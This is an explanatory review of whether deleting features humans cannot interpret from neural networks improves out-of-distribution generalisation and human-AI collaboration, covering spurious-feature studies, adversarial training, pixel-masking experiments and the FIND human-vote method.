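# Removing features that humans cannot interpret from neural networks: effects on generalisation and on human-AI collaboration

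## What is removed, and why it might help

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions or billions of them. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not choose which features of the data the network comes to rely on. A network trained to sort photographs of birds may rely on beaks, on the water behind the bird, or on a pattern in the pixels that nobody has a word for. Interpretability research tries to find out which features a network uses. One proposal in the field is to identify the features people understand and remove the rest from the network. The smaller network might then perform better on data unlike its training data, and people might find it easier to work with.

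### Features

The thing to remove is a *feature*, which here means a property of the input that a network computes and uses. As a network processes an image or a sentence, each of its internal units takes on a number, called its activation. A layer of units therefore produces a list of numbers. A feature can occupy one entry in that list, or it can run along a *direction*, meaning a fixed weighted mix of many entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) writes the whole list as a sum,

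x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction belonging to one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present in the input.

A single unit can look uninterpretable even when each feature it responds to is clear. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is that networks pack more features into a layer than the layer has units, so the features overlap. Deleting such a unit removes both features. What counts as uninterpretable therefore depends partly on how a researcher divides the network into features.

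Researchers also disagree about whether a feature has to make sense to people. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input. Under that definition, uninterpretable features cannot exist, so there would be nothing to remove. *Toy Models of Superposition* finds the same definition too narrow, because if AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. Bereska and Gavves also prefer a definition that does not depend on human understanding, and this subject needs such a definition.

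An *interpretable feature* is a feature whose meaning people can state correctly after seeing what activates it. This test is rough, because people may fail it for a feature that has a human meaning if they saw too few examples. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the literature often calls features "human-interpretable" without any formal criterion.

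### How a final layer weighs features, and how to take one out

In a classifier the last layer does something simple. For each possible answer it computes a score,

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each f is the activation of one feature, each w is the weight of that feature as evidence for the answer, and b is a constant. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights according to how well the features predict the right answers in the training data. If water in the background predicts "waterbird" better than the shape of the bird does, water gets the larger weight.

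*Ablation* sets a feature's activation to a constant so that it no longer carries information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. *Pruning* permanently removes the feature or the weights attached to it. Either way, the term wf no longer varies between inputs.

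Zero is not always a neutral value, though. For example, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) blacked out a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of their test images. The black rectangle may itself count as evidence for a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

Deleting a feature also does not always delete the information it carries. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must dodge obstacles and reach a coin. The researchers found a feature that detects buzzsaws and edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to it. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible on screen, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so *Understanding RL Vision*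 concludes that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers could already interpret this feature, and they removed it to check that their interpretation was correct.

### Accuracy at home and away

*In-distribution* data come from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source, such as another hospital or camera. A network can score well on new in-distribution data and badly on OOD data if it relies on a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. For example, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes skin-lesion images in which coloured patches appear beside benign lesions but never beside malignant ones. A network can learn to classify lesions with patches as benign, which works on these images but fails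 on a malignant lesion with a patch beside it.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, 4,555 show a bird on the matching background and 240 do not. In the test set, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), half of each kind of bird appears on each background. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

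Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on these data, and its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, that figure rose to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

So they kept the features unchanged and replaced the final layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. Over repeated runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. They weighted the mean by how common each group was in training, so it serves as a proxy for in-distribution accuracy. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, worst-group accuracy rose by 41.4 points and mean accuracy fell by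 4.0.

These results are the best support for the general idea of removal, because they show that a network can already contain the features it needs and that turning others down can be enough. They don't test the removal of uninterpretable features, because people knew what the background was and that relying on it would fail.

### Two views of the features nobody can read

The strong form of the hypothesis is that features people cannot interpret are more likely than others to be coincidences in the training data, which helped the network fit that data but will not recur. If so, a person could raise a network's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by deleting the features that made no sense to them, without knowing in advance how the data would change. MIT's course notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* make a milder claim, that making features interpretable tends to improve generalisation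 in practice.

One argument for the strong form rests on the *diversity hypothesis* from the same CoinRun work: interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough. People can interpret a feature only when it is general, meaning that it picks out the same sort of thing from one case to the next. Training on few cases does not push a network to develop general features, because memorising those cases works just as well.

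To test this, the researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels. Two of the researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. With 100 training levels, the agents completed about 63% of unseen levels, and the judges called 20% of the features interpretable on average. With 100,000 levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%.

The trend is strong across the full range but less consistent within it. From 100 to 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by about 11 points while the share of interpretable features fell slightly, to 14%. The judges also disagreed about one agent, with one calling 52.5% of its features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They were not fully blind to which agent was which, and *Understanding RL Vision* calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also compares whole networks, so it does not establish that deleting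 unreadable features would help. Networks with more readable features generalise better, but the unreadable features within a given network may not be the cause of poor generalisation.

A study of emotion recognition in music has the same gap, because it compared two models and did not remove features from either. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) found that a network designed around meaningful features could be more robust than an ordinary one to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool a model.

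The rival view is that uninterpretable features may be real regularities that people miss. AlphaFold illustrates this in chemistry, and Bereska and Gavves expect it to apply more widely as models overtake human abilities and learn features further from human intuition. Both views can be right about different networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of the interpretability researcher's thinking, describes how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models have crisp, human-like concepts, and beyond roughly human-level performance the concepts stay crisp but become alien. If that is right, removing uninterpretable features should do some good in a weak network, where many of them are confused concepts,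 but mostly harm in a very strong one.

The middle of the curve is open to doubt. Cirillo and colleagues report a study of image networks in which people were better at telling what activated a unit in the original network than in a scaled-up one. There is little direct evidence about the far end, since most interpretability research looks for concepts that people already have. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the study of concepts that people do not already have "underexplored".

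Features that humans can interpret may still generalise badly, whichever view of unreadable features is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes CoinRun agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agents ran to the end of the level, a concept humans can easily understand, and typically ignored the coin.

### Why remove a feature, and who has to say so

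People have removed features for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody understands the feature. The second is that the feature is *task-irrelevant*, meaning that people understand it and judge that it should not affect the answer, as with the background behind a bird. The third is that the feature is known to fail on new data, whatever it means.

The reasons can overlap, and in Waterbirds the background is both irrelevant and known to fail. But one can apply without the other. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs carry some useful information about what is in front of them, and when Kirichenko and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on them, accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped slightly. A method can also target features that fail without anyone knowing what they are. *SFP* (2023) describes a procedure that automatically identifies spurious features during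 training and prunes the branches of the network that depend strongly on them, without a person judging what the features mean.

An experiment tests the strong hypothesis only if it removes features because nobody understands them. Most experiments instead remove features that people understand and judge irrelevant, so their successes show that people can recognise unhelpful features when they can interpret them.

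A person can also choose whether to remove only the features they reject or keep only the features they approve. Suppose they have time to look at 100 of a layer's 2,000 features, and they approve 60, reject 10, and cannot make sense of 30. The first policy keeps 1,990 features and the second keeps 60. The policies differ only over the 30 puzzling features and the 1,900 that nobody looked at.

### A worked example

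Suppose a network must identify which of two animals is in a photograph. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 85% of the time, in all conditions. The background does so 95% of the time in the training data, but only 30% after a shift, such as when the photographs start to come from zoos.

A network trained on both clues will follow the background whenever they disagree, because the background is right more often during training. It scores 95% in-distribution and 30% after the shift. A network restricted to shape scores 85% in both conditions, which is 10 points lower in-distribution and 55 points higher after the shift. If a fraction p of inputs comes from the new conditions, the original network's average accuracy is (95 − 65p)%, which equals 85% when p = 10/65, or about 15%. Below that fraction, removing the background lowers average accuracy.

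The network could also have a third clue, a feature that nobody can interpret and that is right 90% of the time everywhere. If the three clues' errors are independent and the final layer weights each clue by its reliability in training, no single clue can outweigh the other two combined, so the network gives the answer that at least two clues support.

| Features the network keeps | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
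|---|---|---|
| Shape, background, uninterpretable feature | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Shape and uninterpretable feature | 90% | 90% |
| Shape and background | 95% | 30% |
| Shape only | 85% | 85% |

In this example, removing the uninterpretable feature can only lower accuracy. If the background has already been removed, accuracy falls by 5 points in all conditions. If the background is still present, accuracy after the shift falls by 53 points, because shape and the uninterpretable feature together had outweighed the background. A person who removes only the features they reject deletes the background and gets 90% accuracy, while a person who keeps only the features they approve also deletes the uninterpretable feature and gets 85%. The uninterpretable feature's presence also weakens the case for removing the background, which then improves overall accuracy only when more than about half of all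 inputs come from the new conditions.

The numbers would support the opposite conclusion if the uninterpretable feature were itself an accident of the training data. The two views disagree mainly about whether it is, and arithmetic cannot settle that.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a real counterpart to the simple version of the example, a set of handwritten digits in which the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in both training and test. The colour of the ink predicts it 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while a network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Removing colour therefore lowered training accuracy by 14 points and raised test accuracy by 56. By the same calculation as before, the grey-image network is more accurate overall once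 about 20% of inputs are shifted. This network is an *oracle comparison* because it depends on somebody knowing beforehand that colour would fail. It shows how much improvement was possible.

People deciding which features to delete seldom know how a deletion will affect the network's performance on new data. They can ablate a feature and measure the effect on the data they have, but that may be a poor guide. In a study of 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution effects of an ablation.

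### Working with the model that is left

The proposal is also meant to make *human-AI collaboration* easier, where a person and a model work on the same task. This covers three activities. A person can edit the model, as the researchers did with the CoinRun agent, which requires reading its features correctly and predicting what a deletion will do. A person can make a decision with the model's advice, like a doctor who looks at a model's verdict on a scan before giving their own, which requires knowing when to overrule it. Or a person can act alongside the model, like a teammate in a game, which requires guessing its next move in time to respond.

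Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, as the worked example suggests. Suppose the person also judges by shape and goes wrong on the same 15% of photographs. A model restricted to shape will repeat that person's mistakes, so its advice cannot raise the pair's accuracy above 85%. Advice based on the feature that nobody understands could raise it to 90%, if the person were willing to follow it. The same overlap may help two teammates in a game, since people can more easily anticipate a partner that judges things as they do. Someone editing the model may find the restricted version the easiest to correct, yet gain nothing from its advice.

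## Image patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers allow something close to a direct test of the strong hypothesis, that features should be deleted because nobody can interpret them. These classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see, or can see but cannot make sense of, and one training method removes many of these patterns. It removes those that a tiny change to the image can reverse, without a person choosing them, and most of them look like noise to people.

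### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An *adversarial example* is a photograph that has been changed, usually too faintly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Researchers had often attributed these errors to statistical flukes in the training data or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the change works by altering features that really predict the right answer.

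Their definitions cover a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f gives each image x a number, scaled so that it averages zero over the data. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is *robustly useful* if some of that correlation survives the worst permitted change:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

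where δ is a change to the pixels and the minimum runs over all changes below a fixed size. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second condition. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 and a permitted change can always lower it by 0.5. Under attack the average becomes −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong label.

Ordinary training ignores this distinction and weights features by usefulness alone. *Adversarial training* does not. At each step the procedure searches for the permitted change to each training image that raises the network's error the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

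E[max loss(x + δ, y)]

where the maximum again runs over the permitted changes. A feature that such a change can reverse now adds to the error, so training pushes its weight down. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests two reasons why networks drop these features altogether: the error grows with the number of features an attack reverses, and non-robust features interfere more with the others that share their layer. Strictly speaking this is not pruning, because the network never comes to depend on the features in the first place.

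### Rebuilding the training set

Ilyas and colleagues also removed features from the training images. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's final features had nearly the same values as for the original. They gave the result the original's label. Features that the adversarially trained network did not use kept whatever values they had in the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network's features.

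They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on normal photographs, with and without an attack.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered test images | Accuracy, attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Rebuilt from robust features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% |

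Removing the fragile features from the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 10 points, but it also fell by nearly 8 points with the control set, so most of the drop may come from rebuilding the images rather than from removing the features.

The other experiment kept only the features that people cannot see. The researchers chose a wrong class for each training image, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and then gave the image that label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture that still looks like a cat is labelled "dog". The researchers picked the wrong class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, giving every image of one class the label of the next.

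Networks trained on these sets were then tested on normal images with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The network trained with random labels scored 63.3%, and the one trained with the fixed rule scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed rule is the more demanding test because all the visible evidence in that training set pointed to the wrong label. A network that learned to use this evidence would classify test cats as dogs and score close to zero. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated both versions and again found that the networks generalised to normal images.

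These features helped on new photographs, which coincidences in the training data would not do. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that uninterpretable features are mostly such coincidences. However, the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the experiment does not show whether the features would also help on photographs from a different source.

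### What adversarial training costs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical model to explain why giving up such features might lower accuracy. In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

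For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone gives the right label only about 51% of the time. Their average gives it about 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels out. An attack can shift each weak feature by 0.06, which is small compared with its natural spread of 1. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of x₁.

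Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − e has an accuracy under attack of at most

e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unmodified inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. To reach 99%, it must be right on at least four fifths of the 5% of inputs where x₁ is wrong, so it must follow the weak features when they disagree with x₁. An attacked input where x₁ is right looks exactly like an input where x₁ is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of these attacked inputs right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and adversarial training produces that classifier.

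Their measurements on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. An ordinary network scored 92.20%. Adversarial training with changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel lowered this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% respectively. It raised accuracy under attacks of those sizes from below 1% to 69.92%, 57.79% and 41.93%.

With few training images, though, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. The gain shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. This fits both views of uninterpretable features. Many weak correlations in a small dataset are accidents, like an uneven split of heads and tails in a few coin tosses, and a network does better without them. In a large dataset, more of the correlations are real, so removing them can lower accuracy.

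Two papers dispute that the trade-off is unavoidable. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in the mathematical model does not produce proper adversarial examples. Once the weak features have shifted, the other label is more probable, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard image datasets, pictures of different classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and it attributes the loss of accuracy to current training methods. If so, better methods might remove fragile features with less loss of accuracy, but existing methods still reduce accuracy by the amounts measured.

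### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for meaningless patterns already present in images, unlike the changes that researchers add to create adversarial examples. Starting from a full CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until 5% of the pixels were left, about 50 out of 1,024.

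The networks classified these scattered dots as accurately as whole photographs, and one scored 92.5% on both. Average confidence was slightly higher on the dots for all three types of network in the study. Four people who classified 100 such images averaged 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on full images. The four were probably using colour, since a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

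To test whether the dots were a real pattern or a quirk of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the surviving pixels. These networks also scored 92.5% on test images masked in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the dots are valid statistical signals in the dataset. However, the first network's answer determined which pixels survived, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal that answer to the new networks. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still scored about 50%, five times better than guessing, although the images contained almost nothing a person could recognise.

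This experiment is close to the reverse of the proposal. It removed nearly everything that people could interpret and kept the rest, and accuracy barely changed. High accuracy on a test set is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the parts of an image that people would point to.

Reliance on such patterns also causes problems for people who work with the model. If a network's answer depends on scattered dots, a faithful explanation has to show those dots. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour sensible-looking explanations may mislead people about how the model works. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that a network's explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network uses non-robust features.

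People can interpret some of the patterns but would call them irrelevant to the task. In ImageNet photographs, the pixels that were enough for a network to recognise a giant panda included some of the bamboo, and those that were enough for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table.

### Corrupted images, new sources and new tasks

People cope better than networks with many kinds of image distortion, which is a reason to expect features like the ones people use to generalise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three standard networks on twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and rotation. People did better on nearly all twelve, although they saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

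The best recent evidence for removing these features comes from medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with and without adversarial training on five datasets, including tissue slides and retinal scans. They tested the networks on clean images and on images with corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% and raised it on corrupted images from 24.89% to 45.78%. On the retinal scans, clean accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60% and corrupted accuracy rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays.

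By the calculation in the earlier worked example, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall once about 37% of the slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are corrupted. A hospital with well-kept equipment might never reach those levels. Mouton and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment, and networks that could learn only from non-robust features scored 59.24% on clean tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. So non-robust features carry real information in medical images too, but most of it is lost when the image quality changes.

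Simpler methods can provide some of this benefit. Mouton and colleagues did not train their ordinary networks on corrupted images, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. Carter and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels from one CIFAR-10 network during training and testing. Its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 points.

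Results are much less favourable for images from new sources, whose contents can differ, than for corrupted images, which keep their original contents. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks on several kinds of shift. The networks' accuracy on corrupted photographs fell roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on normal ones. It fell by more than that proportion on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, from unusual angles and against unfamiliar backgrounds.

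The cause seems to be that these networks rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class of image or a random class, and compared the networks' accuracy on the two. With random backgrounds, an ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and its most heavily adversarially trained version lost 18.9%. They found a similar effect on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds. All ten networks trained against attacks with a limited total size had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatching images than ordinary networks did, as did six of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on each pixel.

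Their explanation is that if a network relies only on the object, an attack with a limited total size can be concentrated on the object. If the network also relies on the background, the attack has to be split between the two and does less damage to each. Adversarial training therefore encourages a network to use the background, even when the background is the weaker clue. This argument does not apply to an attack limited only in how much it can change each pixel, because such an attack can alter everything at once. In that case a network relies on the background only if the background is harder to disturb than the object.

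This resembles the worked example, where deleting the uninterpretable feature made the network's answer depend on the background. Removing features that people cannot interpret can make a network rely more on features that they can interpret and would reject. A 2025 survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, also cites a finding that adversarial training lowers accuracy on some out-of-distribution datasets.

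A study of sound recordings had a more encouraging result. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at single birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left running in the wild, where several birds may sing at once. Adversarial training improved the average score by up to 10.5% in relative terms. The gains tended to be larger where the recordings differed more from the training data, but this finding is tentative because there were only seven test sets. The researchers treat adversarial training as a way of adding variety to the training data, and that variety could explain the gain whether or not the lost features were uninterpretable.

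Features learned through adversarial training can also work better on new tasks than those from standard training. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze the features of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer for each of twelve other image tasks. The adversarially trained features had higher average accuracy on all twelve, though some differences were too small to matter. Accuracy was 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR-10, and 81.16% against 60.08% on CIFAR-100. When they retrained the whole network for each task, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and vanished on several other tasks.

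These gains came from features that were worse at the original task. In one comparison, adversarial training lowered a network's ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%. After transfer to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network reached 97.27% accuracy, compared with 96.08% for the standard one. For most of the twelve tasks, however, training against very small changes worked best, and this removes only the most fragile features. Transfer is also an easier test than an unannounced shift, because the network gets labelled examples of the new task.

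### Imperceptible or uninterpretable?

The main objection to using this evidence is that people might be able to understand some features they cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definition is based only on the size of a change, not on human understanding. A faint watermark in the corner of every cat picture would be non-robust, but anyone could understand it after turning up the contrast. Carter's dots, by contrast, are visible but mean nothing to people.

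*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features either because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot think in terms of fine patterns spread across a whole image. Only the second reason would make a feature uninterpretable in the sense that matters here. The paper also describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. Their guesses were well above chance on most images, so not everything that misleads a network is opaque to people.

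Other researchers questioned whether non-robust features were a separate kind of feature. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a useful non-robust feature could be a useful robust one mixed with useless noise, in which case people could see the predictive part. Ilyas and colleagues replied that, if so, a network trained on the mislabelled images would not have generalised. Goh also showed that a little information from visible features leaks into the randomly relabelled set. Leakage cannot explain the result from the set relabelled by a fixed rule, because the visible features in that set pointed to the wrong class.

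Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes the examples that use non-robust features from those that do not, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs". The distinction matters because removing a bug should not harm generalisation.

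Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the reply most favourable to the strong hypothesis in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a real feature of the world should help with more than one kind of learning. To test this, they built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks without labels, for instance by having a network fill in missing patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. For one such method on CIFAR-10, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy obtained with natural images, and non-robust features gave 43%. On a larger set of small photographs, the figures were 78% and 7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to learning from labels.

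This makes non-robust features look less like the hidden regularities that AlphaFold might find and more like the background in Waterbirds. But Li and colleagues varied the method of learning, not the source of the data. They also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured features that suit that kind of training.

Even if all non-robust features were uninterpretable, removing them would not leave a network that people can interpret. Adversarial training does make networks easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each network's error, and the maps followed edges and outlines for adversarially trained networks but looked like static for ordinary ones. Yet when Carter and colleagues masked images for an adversarially trained network, it also gave confident answers from a few scattered pixels that meant nothing to people.

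## Switching off hidden features by human vote or for lack of approval

Two methods remove or weaken features based on what people approve, whereas adversarial training removes them without human inspection. In FIND, people look at every feature in the last hidden layer of a text classifier, and the researchers switch off those that fail a vote. In explanation-guided exposure minimisation, a person approves explanations of individual answers, and the method weakens features that were inactive in the approved cases. Neither method targets only the features that people cannot interpret. FIND switches off irrelevant features as well as uninterpretable ones, and exposure minimisation weakens inactive features whether or not anyone could interpret them.

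### Thirty features and a vote

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) uses small convolutional networks that process text with filters. Each filter scores every run of words of a fixed length (two, three or four words), and its highest score becomes the activation of one feature. With ten filters for each length, a network has 30 features.

To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the feature's activation and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

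relevance passed from k to j = R_k · z_jk / (ε + sum of all contributions to k)

Here R_k is the relevance of unit k, z_jk is unit j's contribution to unit k, and ε is a small number that keeps the division stable. Repeating this down to the input gives every word a score, though in these networks only the highest-scoring run of words receives any relevance. The researchers gathered these phrases from all the training texts into a word cloud for each feature, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

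Ten crowd workers then judged each cloud. For example, if the task was to tell surgeons from nurses, they could answer "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either". In the two main experiments, a feature stayed on only if the majority chose the class that the network's weights favoured.

A feature could fail for three reasons. If the network counted the "love" phrases as evidence of a bad review, the workers would pick the other class. If the task was to sort products into categories, the phrases would be clear but irrelevant. And if a cloud held fragments with nothing in common, workers would presumably choose "either" or split their votes. The form had no separate answer for a cloud that made no sense, so the votes do not show how many features failed because workers could not understand them. FIND follows the stricter of the two policies described earlier, since it deletes puzzling features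 by default, but any improvement could come entirely from deleting features that people understood and rejected.

In compact form, the last layer's calculation is softmax(Wf + b), where f lists the 30 activations, W the weights and b the constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. FIND changes this to

softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where Q is a grid of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature from every class's score. The researchers then froze the filters and retrained the remaining weights in the last layer on the original training data. The later method of Kirichenko and colleagues also retrains only the last layer, but it needs balanced data. FIND needs no such data, because the votes take over that role.

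### Did the votes pick the right features?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran a feasibility study to check whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews so that some features would be poor. Workers rated how well each cloud matched the class it supported, and the researchers then switched off the ten features rated best, the ten in the middle or the ten rated worst. They measured the result by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of a class's texts that the network finds and the share of its guesses for that class that are right.

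| Features switched off | F1, restaurant reviews (good or bad) | F1, product reviews (four categories) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Ten middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |

The ratings were informative, since deleting the features that people rated highest hurt the networks' performance most. The case for deleting the worst-rated features is much weaker. The gain of 0.011 on restaurant reviews is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 across the three networks the researchers trained. On product reviews, deleting them lowered F1 slightly, so even the worst-rated features held some useful information.

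A cloud could be readable and still get a low rating. Some workers took one of the worst-rated clouds for restaurant reviews to be positive, while the network used it as evidence for a negative review.

### New sources of text

The feasibility study tested networks on the same kind of text they had learned from, while a later experiment tested networks on text from new sources. The researchers trained networks to tell Christian from atheist posts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, and then tested them on web pages about the same two subjects. The votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features on average. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. If F1 averaged as accuracy does, the edited networks would be better overall once about 27% of texts came from the new source.

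This is among the clearest gains from a person deleting hidden features. On the web pages, the F1 score for the atheist class alone rose by about 15 points. The word clouds suggest why. Many of the prominent words for atheism were names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, presumably of people who posted in the atheist group. A name is easy to read and obviously irrelevant to whether a web page is about atheism.

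Networks trained on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery changed much less. The votes switched off 6 features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in happy reviews by parents. F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain that most of these features were already relevant, so there was little to fix.

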